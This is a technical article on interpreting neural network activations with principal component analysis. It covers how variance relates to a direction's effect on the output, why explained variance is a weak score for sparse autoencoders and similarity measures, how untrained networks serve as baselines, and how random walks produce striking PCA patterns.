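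AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay. Changing either the optimizer or the block greatly reduced the outliers, and changing both almost eliminated them. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between Pre-Norm layers and optimizers that adapt each weight separately.

Outliers have also been linked to rank collapse. In a Pre-Norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, *K* peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where different inputs had the most similar activations. If the activation vectors become more alike, the participation ratio falls, so at least one of the two terms must grow.

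As He and colleagues acknowledge, all of that growth could occur in the second term. In Everett's untrained one-matrix networks, for example, all the neurons contribute almost equally to the dominant direction, so *K* stays close to 1. Collapse therefore doesn't produce outlier neurons unless something also favors the neuron axes. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam favors these axes because it is inefficient at increasing the correlations between neurons, and that SOAP's rotations avoid the problem.

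Muon also does not treat each weight separately, but the evidence on it is less consistent. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares language models trained with Muon and Adam on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two.

The choice between Muon and Adam may also have little effect on the spectrum. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Top10E, presumably the share of energy in the ten strongest directions, averaged 0.745 over the layers of GPT-2 Medium with Adam and 0.733 with Muon. Measuring neuron shares in the same two models would show whether the optimizer had rotated the strongest directions toward the neuron axes while leaving the spectrum similar.

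## Does a high-variance direction matter for what the network computes?

A high-variance direction can matter, but its effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to changes along it. A layer with random weights responds about equally to every direction, so in an untrained network the top principal components cause most of the variation in the next layer. Training can change this. In one small trained network, a feature that explained about 5% of the variance determined one output as fully as a feature that explained over 50% determined the other.

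### Variance times squared sensitivity

Take one number that the network outputs, such as its score for a class, and write it as $f(x)$, where $x$ is the activation vector at some layer. Near the average activation vector $\mu$, the output is roughly linear:

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + g^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each unit. The sensitivity of the output along the *j*-th PC is the slope in that direction, $s_j = g^{\top}v_j$. Positions along different PCs are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the output's variance simply add up:

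$$\mathrm{Var}(f) \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\, s_j^2.$$

Each PC therefore contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity. Suppose one PC has a variance of 60 and a sensitivity of 0.01, and another has a variance of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1. The first contributes 60 × 0.0001, or 0.006, and the second contributes 0.1. The second PC therefore has about 17 times more effect, despite having 600 times less variance.

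The slope at the average activation can be a poor measure of a direction's effect if the network is strongly nonlinear. For example, if the output is the square of the position along some direction, and that position averages zero, the slope at the average is zero even though the output depends entirely on that position. Averaging the squared slope over many inputs avoids this problem. For Gaussian activations, if a PC's variance times its average squared slope is close to zero, the PC has almost no effect on the output.

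In an untrained network, the next layer's weights are independent of the current layer's PCs. At width 512, with weights of variance 1/512, the squared sensitivities of the next layer's pre-activations to any given direction add up to 1, give or take about 6%. A PC that explains 30% of the variance therefore produces about 30% of the variance in the next layer's pre-activations. Its effect on a single random output is less predictable, because that output's weights may be nearly perpendicular to the PC.

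Before training, a direction's variance is therefore a fair guide to its influence on the network's output. Gradient descent then adjusts the later weights to particular directions, so a low-variance direction can come to have more influence than a high-variance one.

### Equally important features with unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using tasks in which they controlled the importance of each feature. In the simplest experiment, a network with four hidden layers received several dozen random bits and gave two yes-or-no answers, one for an easy feature, the value of one input, and one for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

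The trained network answered both questions perfectly on new data, and computed both answers linearly from the same last hidden layer of 64 units. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only around 5%, according to the figures in a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

A feature with two equally common values moves the average activation vector between two points, and the variance it explains is proportional to the squared distance between them. If the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as the hard one, its two points are about 3.2 times as far apart. For the network to be equally confident in both answers, its output weights must be about 3.2 times as sensitive along the hard feature's direction. Variance times squared sensitivity is then the same for both features.

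An intervention by Lampinen and colleagues supports this. They calculated the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip the answer for either feature on every input without changing the other answer, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the other.

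The top two PCs of this network's activations show two clean clusters sorted by the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. With only those two PCs, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard feature into later and later PCs.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature first, and that feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

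The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute the hard feature. A network can combine four bits through various intermediate results, and those results take up variance that the final answer doesn't explain. The researchers also measured the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four bits. When they used this measure and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

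A linear readout could recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, where that feature already explained more variance than the hard one. Some of the ordering that PCA shows after training was therefore present before training.

How much variance a feature explains depends on more than its simplicity. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, earlier features generally explained more variance at the point where the model output them. The bias toward simple features can also reverse. In convolutional networks without skip connections, an object's color explained the most variance and was the easiest feature to learn, but in ResNets trained on the same images, shape explained the most, although it was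 the hardest to learn. When distractor objects were added to the images, color and texture explained more variance than shape in the ResNets. No fixed correction could therefore convert a feature's variance into its importance in all these cases.

### A high-variance direction with no effect

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a network with a single input $x$ and ten hidden ReLU units that learns to output $x^2$. The output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, so the only direction in activation space that affects it is that of the output weights $w$. The post predicts that PCA on the activations will probably not find this direction.

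A commenter on the post tried the experiment, found two dominant PCs, and explained them for a network without biases. Let $E$ be the vector of ten input weights, which embeds $x$ in the hidden layer. A positive $x$ gives the activation vector $x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(E)$, and a negative one gives $|x|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-E)$. All the activations therefore lie on two rays, along $\mathrm{ReLU}(E)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-E)$. The commenter checked that the top two PCs span roughly the same plane as these rays. PCA recovers how the network encodes its input, not how it produces its output.

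The example becomes starker if we work out the PCs. Write the activation vector as

$$a = \frac{x}{2}E + \frac{|x|}{2}|E|,$$

where $|E|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $E$. Suppose that $x$ is a standard Gaussian variable and that the positive and negative parts of $E$ have equal length. Then PC1 lies along $E$, tracks $x$, and explains 73% of the variance. PC2 lies along $|E|$, tracks $|x|$, and explains the other 27%. (This is the same split as between the linear and nonlinear parts of a random ReLU unit.)

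Without biases in the hidden layer, the closest this network can come to $x^2$ is a V-shaped curve proportional to $|x|$. Its output then depends only on PC2, so PC1 has no effect on it despite explaining nearly three-quarters of the variance. With biases, the network can fit $x^2$ better, but its activations no longer lie in the plane, and the components no longer divide as cleanly into one that affects the output and one that doesn't.

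PCA on the activations misses $w$, but the commenter pointed out that PCA on the gradients gives a multiple of it. With squared error loss, for instance, the gradient with respect to the activations is always a multiple of $w$, so $w$ is the only component. If we use the gradient of the output instead, it is $w$ for every input, so subtracting the average would leave only zeros.

The gradients also don't show which directions the activations vary in. Part of $w$ may point out of the plane, where the activations never vary, and that part has no effect on the output for any input in the data. Finding the directions that matter therefore requires both the variance and the sensitivity.

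This is much harder in a realistic network. In the post's example, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. The ten-dimensional subspaces have to overlap, and later layers may use only one direction in each. The gradients then point in thousands of directions instead of one. Some methods decompose activations and gradients together, but a participant in the discussion who had worked on one found it brittle and painful to train.

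### Weak directions in an image classifier

Harlev, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, looked for useful information in the low-variance PCs of a larger network. They took a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and standardized each activation to mean 0 and variance 1. After each of its eight residual blocks, they kept only the first *k* PCs and trained three simple classifiers on the result:

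- A nearest-neighbor classifier takes a vote among the ten most similar training images.
- A class-center classifier picks the class whose average activation vector is closest.
- A support vector machine (SVM) learns flat boundaries between the classes.

In the first four blocks, nearest-neighbor accuracy peaked at about 100 PCs and then fell considerably. Class-center accuracy also peaked at about 100 PCs but did not fall afterward. The SVM kept improving with more PCs and did best with the complete activations. The low-variance PCs therefore contained information about the classes, not just noise.

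The classifiers probably differ because of how they use distance. In ordinary Euclidean distance, each PC counts in proportion to its variance, so a low-variance PC has little effect on the first two methods even if it separates two classes well. An SVM can give that PC a large weight. The finding that about 100 PCs determine nearest-neighbor accuracy is therefore partly a result of how the nearest-neighbor method measures distance.

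From the fifth block onward, all three classifiers matched the network's own accuracy with at most ten PCs. In the last three blocks, two or three PCs were enough for 90% of that accuracy. Across the second half of the network, the PCs needed to reach this level explained only 20–40% of the variance. Harlev and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse. The percentages are consistent with that explanation, since two or three PCs would explain 22–33% of the variance if all ten classes had completely collapsed.

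These results show what a new classifier can extract from the activations, but not that the network's own later layers use the same information. An SVM might also improve with more PCs in a network with random weights, but the experiment did not test such a network.

### Why explained variance is a weak score for reconstructions

Researchers often use explained variance to judge whether a simplified description of the activations is complete. In the earlier example with variances of 60 and 0.1, keeping only the higher-variance PC would preserve 99.8% of the variance in those two directions but remove 94% of their effect on the output.

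The problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Lampinen and colleagues note that SAEs are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, so they are biased toward high-variance features and may miss others that the model's computation depends on.

K-means clustering, a much cruder method, can explain almost as much variance as an SAE. It sorts the activation vectors into groups and replaces each vector with its group's average. In an informal experiment on two layers of the small language model Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 groups explained 72–87% of the variance. This was comparable to basic SAEs, though better ones often exceed 90%. (An earlier version of the result was as high as 90% under a different definition of explained variance.) In a replication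 on GPT-2, clustering explained about 87%, compared with about 95% for an SAE that used 32 dictionary entries at a time.

The clustering score does depend on structure in the data. Choosing one of 16,384 groups conveys 14 bits of information, and information theory implies that 14 bits can explain at most 4% of the variance of isotropic Gaussian vectors of width 512. The activations must therefore form real clusters, or have their variance concentrated in a few directions, or both.

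A method could explain a large share of the variance simply because the variance is concentrated in a few directions. If one direction holds 70% of the variance and the positions along it are Gaussian, 16 groups placed along that direction would explain about 69% of the total. In trained language models, massive activations can give the first principal component an even larger share. A method can therefore reconstruct most of the variance while ignoring nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

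A more informative test puts the reconstructed activations back into the network and measures how much worse its predictions become. This weights errors by their effect on the output, so even a small error counts if it lies in a direction to which the output is sensitive.

### How the top PCs can dominate similarity measures

Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Its linear version can be written in terms of principal components:

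$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,(u_i^{\top}u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ belong to one network and $\lambda'_j$ to the other. The vector $u_i$ lists every input's position along the *i*-th PC, scaled to length 1. Agreement between two PCs is weighted in proportion to the product of their variances, so the strongest PCs get far more weight than their share of the variance.

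Suppose PC1 explains 50% of the variance in each of two networks, and 100 other PCs explain 0.5% each. The networks' CKA is 0.99 if they share only PC1 and 0.01 if they share everything except PC1, even though half of the variance is shared in both cases.

A high CKA doesn't require learning either. Two wide random networks with the same architecture have activations that are nearly rotated copies of each other. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so theirs would be close to 1 before training.

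Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with representational similarity analysis (RSA), though they did not test CKA. RSA computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each network, then correlates the two sets of distances. Two networks that both computed hard odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave much the same result as Euclidean distance.

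Giving every direction equal weight would not solve this, because many directions contain only noise. In the 64-unit layer from the first experiment, the two outputs can depend on at most two directions, so equal weighting would give most of the weight to the other 62, which have no effect on the outputs.

### When high-variance directions do matter

High-variance directions often matter for what the network computes. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the easy feature dominated the top PCs and also determined one of the two answers. Removing the top PCs damaged that answer first. The AlexNet experiments by Dey and colleagues also suggest that high-variance directions matter. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers apparently compute within small subspaces, so they may rely on high-variance directions too.

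The formula implies that, if nothing is known about the sensitivities, the PC with the most variance is the best guess for the one with the most effect. This guess is wrong only when later weights respond unusually weakly to a high-variance direction or unusually strongly to a low-variance one.

A feature's variance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had already learned both features, using labels that each feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This was apparently because the easy feature had larger variance, although that variance had not made it more important in the original task.

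Several commenters on the Apollo post argued that activations are still a good place to start, since a layer's activations contain all the information that later layers need for a prediction. They suggested testing each candidate direction by changing the activations along it and watching the output. The Apollo researchers agreed that their examples were not conclusive, but doubted that such tests could distinguish the network's own feature from another direction that points almost the same way.

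The method used to choose the directions can also bias the results of interventions. If researchers test only the top PCs, they may show that every one of them affects the output and still miss a low-variance direction that matters just as much. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the network's behavior as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known directions explain. In their two-feature network, this check would reveal that a direction was missing, because no change along the easy feature's direction could account for the second answer.

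## How can an untrained network serve as a baseline for interpretability claims?

Researchers can run the same analysis on a trained network and on one with random weights. If the results match, they are not evidence of learning, although they may still describe both networks correctly. For example, random transformers often do about as well as trained ones on several common scores for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in activations. The fair choice of random network depends on the claim, because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement.

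### What a null model can rule out

A null model is a version of a system that lacks the property in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested so many points in the salmon's brain that some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

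Principal components (PCs) of an untrained network can also correlate with a meaningful label by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. It averages each sentence's token vectors and tests every PC in every layer for a correlation with the review's sentiment. Some PCs pass the usual 5% significance threshold, as about one in twenty would by chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

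A simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this probably wasn't luck. Random layers preserve much of their input, so words like "awful" and "wonderful" still affect the average vector. Sentiment can therefore be read from this network's activations even though the network hasn't learned to compute it. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because the effect is real. The result looks unremarkable only when compared with other random networks, which show the same effect.

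A formal test computes the same statistic for the trained network and for *B* random ones. If the trained network has the most extreme value, the p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. When applied to classifiers trained on activations, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

For explained variance, the size of the gap between trained and untrained networks matters more than its p-value. Guth and colleagues proved that wide random networks with the same architecture have nearly identical spectra. So if the top ten PCs explain 33% of the variance in a trained network and close to 32% in each of 20 random networks, the difference could be statistically significant but would hardly matter.

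Two networks with equal explained variance don't necessarily represent the same things. The top ten principal components could explain 30% of the variance in both networks but separate the inputs by brightness in one and by object type in the other.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

As noted earlier, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation vector $x$ from a few directions in a large dictionary:

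$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is the strength of that direction, which is zero for most $j$. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. An encoder calculates the strengths from $x$, and a decoder adds up the directions. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension of the stream, which makes 262,144 for the largest model, and used 32 of them at a time. They compared the ordinary trained models with four alternatives:

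- The step-0 models have their original random weights from before the first update.
- The resampled models replace every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- A third group resamples the inner layers in the same way but keeps the trained embeddings.
- The noise control keeps the trained weights but replaces the input embedding with fresh Gaussian noise at every position, so a word gets a different vector each time it appears.

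Their main measure was an automated interpretability score. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of what they have in common. It then receives passages with some tokens highlighted and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the latent. A score of 0.5 means these judgments are no better than chance, and 1 means they perfectly separate the correct highlights from the incorrect ones.

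In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in small models such as Pythia-70m. Explained variance and cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors also did not reliably distinguish trained from random models. These results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the dictionary size.

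The interpretability score also did not distinguish a poor SAE from better ones. On Pythia-1b, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the full-sized SAEs, but its latents received similar scores.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. This entropy is zero if the latent responds to only one token. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, so later latents tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, but it stayed low in random models. For example, one latent in a partly randomized Pythia-6.9b responded to the token "lat" wherever it appeared, including inside "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

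The noise control had the highest entropy even though its latents had poor descriptions, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and had descriptions that predicted their activity well.

### Why random activations can suit an SAE

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both involving superposition. In superposition, vectors represent more features than they have dimensions, which works because only a few features are active at once.

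The first hypothesis is that text already has this structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input to a linear layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. The output is then $Wx = (WD)z$, so the same few features are active, and their new directions are the columns of $WD$.

The other hypothesis is that random layers make their inputs sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer ReLU network. An SAE could describe the original data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference was small once both had passed through the network. This suggests that random networks produce fairly sparse activations whatever the input. Pretrained word vectors also became easier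 for an SAE to describe after passing through a random network.

Concentrated variance might explain some of this improvement. With Gaussian weights, no biases and isotropic Gaussian inputs, a random network of this shape (256 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 256 outputs) should reduce the centered participation ratio from 256 to about 140. An SAE could then explain the same share of variance with fewer latents because the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, even if the network created no sparse features. Comparing the outputs with Gaussian data with the same covariance would separate these two explanations.

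Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis explains the results in transformers. Single-token latents fit the first hypothesis well. The skip connections in a random transformer carry each token's vector forward, and an SAE with 262,144 latents has enough for several per token in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

### Replies and later tests

In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters attributed random networks' high scores to the scoring method. "Activates on this token" is the easiest kind of description for a language model to write and check, so a random network full of single-token latents will score well. One commenter said they would bet strongly that the features from random networks are much worse.

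Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023, in its first paper on SAEs. In a one-layer model with random weights, many features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones, but they object to using the average score as proof.

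It might be better to measure what the network computes than what its activations contain. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a feedforward layer and another on its output. They measured how much each active output latent responds to a small change in each active input latent. With 32 active latents on each side, this gives 1,024 numbers per token. In the middle of Pythia-410m, fewer of these numbers were large in the trained model than in a random one, so output latents depended strongly on fewer input latents.

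The gap was modest for ordinary SAEs but much larger when Farnik and colleagues also trained the SAEs to keep these numbers small, which took about twice as much computation as training a single SAE. But they counted how many of the numbers exceeded fixed thresholds, so part of the gap could come from a difference in overall scale. Dividing each model's numbers by their typical size would rule this out.

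Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. They kept the trained language model Gemma-2-2B intact and trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent responds stay random, although its threshold can change.
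- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. With about 160 active latents, one type of SAE explained 79% of the variance with a soft-frozen decoder and 85% after full training. For another type, the average interpretability score was 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 after full training. The soft-frozen version also matched or beat the fully trained one at editing facts, such as changing the model's output for the country Paris is in without changing its output for the language spoken there.

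But a soft-frozen decoder is not very random, because its tens of thousands of latents can each still learn a great deal. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting value. That is large for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

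The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse on several measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. On the editing test, a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. A frozen decoder came close only in predicting a concept from a single latent, and at one sparsity level it matched full training at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

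Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have also been tested on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and some features were active far more often than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

This is less surprising given that the most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all activity, and so for roughly that share of the variance. An SAE can therefore score well mainly by finding these features, much as a description of activations can score well by capturing the top few PCs.

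The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 latents were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. A latent found in a trained model but not in a random one might therefore be missing only because the second SAE started from different weights.

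### Random walks across layers and training steps

PCA can also produce a striking pattern when the points form a sequence, such as one token's activation vectors at successive layers or a network's weights at successive training steps. This effect is separate from the concentration of variance across inputs at a single layer.

Suppose each point is the previous one plus a random step, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, and the steps average to zero. This is a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that if the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the share of variance explained by the *k*-th PC is

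$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

PC1 therefore explains 60.8% of the variance, PC2 explains 15.2%, and the first 12 PCs together explain about 95%, even if the steps are equally likely to go in any direction.

This happens because random steps in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues are nearly the same for every such walk. With *n* steps, the *k*-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/(1-\cos(\pi k/n))$, or roughly to $1/k^2$. Dividing $1/k^2$ by its sum over all *k*, which is $\pi^2/6$, gives the *k*-th component's share of the variance, roughly $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$.

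These percentages are for centered data. Without centering, the top direction of a walk that starts at the origin holds 81% of the energy and the next one 9%. (The total used in one step of the published proof leaves out the centering, but the requirement that the shares add up to 1 corrects for this.)

The walk also looks directed when projected onto the PCs. Its position along PC *k* follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, so it moves steadily from one end of PC1 to the other, and out and then back along PC2. A plot of PC1 against PC2 looks like a smooth arc, although the underlying process has no direction.

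Momentum doesn't change the limiting percentages of variance that the PCs explain. If the steps have a constant average direction, PC1 aligns with that drift in a long walk, and the remaining PCs behave like those of an ordinary random walk. A pull toward the origin eventually reduces the share of variance in the first few PCs, because later points become less correlated with earlier ones.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that earlier studies had found that two PCs typically explain over 80% of the variance in a network's weights during training. In a random walk without drift, two PCs explain 76% of the variance. When they examined real training runs, including one of a large image classifier, the eigenvalues and projected paths resembled those of a random walk with drift. Two dominant PCs are therefore weak evidence that training stays within a plane with special meaning.

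*The purposeful drunkard*, an online essay, applies the same warning to the residual stream, which can behave like a random walk across layers because every block adds to it. The essay describes plots in which the position along one PC grows with depth while the position along another peaks in the middle layers and then returns to its starting value. A random walk produces the same curves, so the plots alone do not establish that two separate processes are at work.

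The approximation is good even for a shallow transformer. With 12 blocks and perpendicular updates of equal size, PC1 explains 61.5% of the variance and PC2 explains 15.6%. An untrained Pre-Norm transformer roughly meets these conditions, because each block has its own random weights and adds a vector of similar length. In Everett's residual networks with one matrix per block, the ReLU outputs partly align, so the walk drifts and PC1 should explain more of the variance.

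A commenter on the essay suggested checking the eigenvalues with a permutation test. Reordering the layers doesn't change the eigenvalues, because PCA ignores the order of the points. Shuffling each unit's values separately destroys the correlations, but a random walk would also differ from its shuffled version, so this test can't rule out a random walk. A better null comes from giving each block's update a random sign and adding the updates up again. If the original spectrum differs clearly from the spectra of many walks made this way, the updates have some shared direction.

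A smooth arc may still reflect a meaningful change in the network. Another commenter has seen cases where a network developed in stages and the turning point along PC2 matched the middle of that development. They had only partly worked out why, and advised caution both in treating the arc as meaningful and in dismissing it. Independent evidence, such as a change in the model's behavior at the same step, would make it more convincing that the turning point is meaningful.

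### Which control isolates which cause?

Suppose a few principal components explain most of the variance in a trained network's activations on real inputs. Each control below changes one part of that setup, and the difference between its result and the original shows how much that part matters.

| Control | What a remaining gap would show |
|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | Training changed the result, through the size of the weights, their arrangement, or both |
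| Weights resampled to match the trained means and variances | The arrangement of the trained weights matters, not just their overall size |
| Trained embeddings with resampled inner layers | The trained inner layers add something that the trained token vectors don't explain |
| Same trained network, shuffled inputs | The result depends on something the shuffling destroyed, such as word order |
| Same trained network, isotropic noise | The result depends on structure in the inputs, so the weights alone don't produce it |

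In embedding-only training, which Zhong and Andreas used, the embeddings can adapt to the particular layers that are frozen. Heap and colleagues instead moved already trained embeddings into a network with new random layers, so the embeddings could not adapt to those layers. If the top PCs explain much more of the variance after embedding-only training than in Heap and colleagues' setup, this adaptation is a likely cause.

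The input controls are more informative when researchers also run them on an untrained network. If real inputs concentrate the variance in both networks and noise spreads it out in both, the data probably cause most of the concentration. If real inputs concentrate it only in the trained network, training has changed how the network responds to them.

Every comparison also needs the same centering and sample size, since a large mean or a small sample can by itself create a gap between the two networks. Equal numbers of tokens may not be enough if attention makes tokens within a text more alike in one network than in the other. Repeating the analysis with more documents would show whether the gap persists.

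Several random networks make a better baseline than one, particularly when the networks are narrow relative to their depth, because the spectrum can then vary a lot from seed to seed. An SAE comparison needs several seeds for both the network and the SAE. Heap and colleagues used five seeds to estimate the uncertainty for Pythia-70m, their smallest model. Repeating this for the larger models would take more compute, but the trained and random versions of those models had the most similar scores.

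### When a fresh initialization is the wrong null

Training often changes the size of the weights considerably, so a trained network could differ from a fresh initialization simply because its weights are larger, even if it has not learned any particular features. The results of Heap and colleagues support this concern. Their resampled models, which kept the trained means and variances, were more similar to the trained models than the step-0 models were, most clearly in the total activity of the SAE latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible.

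How much the size of the weights matters depends on the architecture. In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number leaves each PC's share of the variance unchanged. In a tanh network, larger weights can move the network from the ordered phase to the chaotic one. In a Pre-Norm transformer, larger weights in a block make its output larger relative to the residual stream.

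Attention is particularly sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. At width 512 with GPT-2's initialization, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2. By the earlier formula for random scores, a layer that attends to 512 tokens then keeps only about 0.008% of the variance between them, leaving aside the skip connection. If the query and key weights were three times as large, the scores would be nine times as large and the layer would keep about 5%, or 600 times as much, even though neither network has been trained.

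But matching the size of the weights isn't always right, because training changes their size. If the claim is that training concentrated the variance, the step-0 model is the right comparison, because changing the size of the weights is one way training could have done it. If the claim is that the top PCs reflect specific features the network learned, the resampled model is fairer, because it rules out the simpler explanation that the weights just grew.

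A trained weight matrix may also stretch a few directions far more than the rest, which independent Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance would not reproduce. A stricter baseline would keep each trained matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and randomize the directions. Any remaining gap between the trained and randomized networks would then have to come from which directions the weights stretch and how those directions line up with the data and with the other layers.

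*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotation doesn't change explained variance, so this null would be useless for testing it, but it is a good test of whether individual neurons are special, as in the experiments by Elhage and colleagues.
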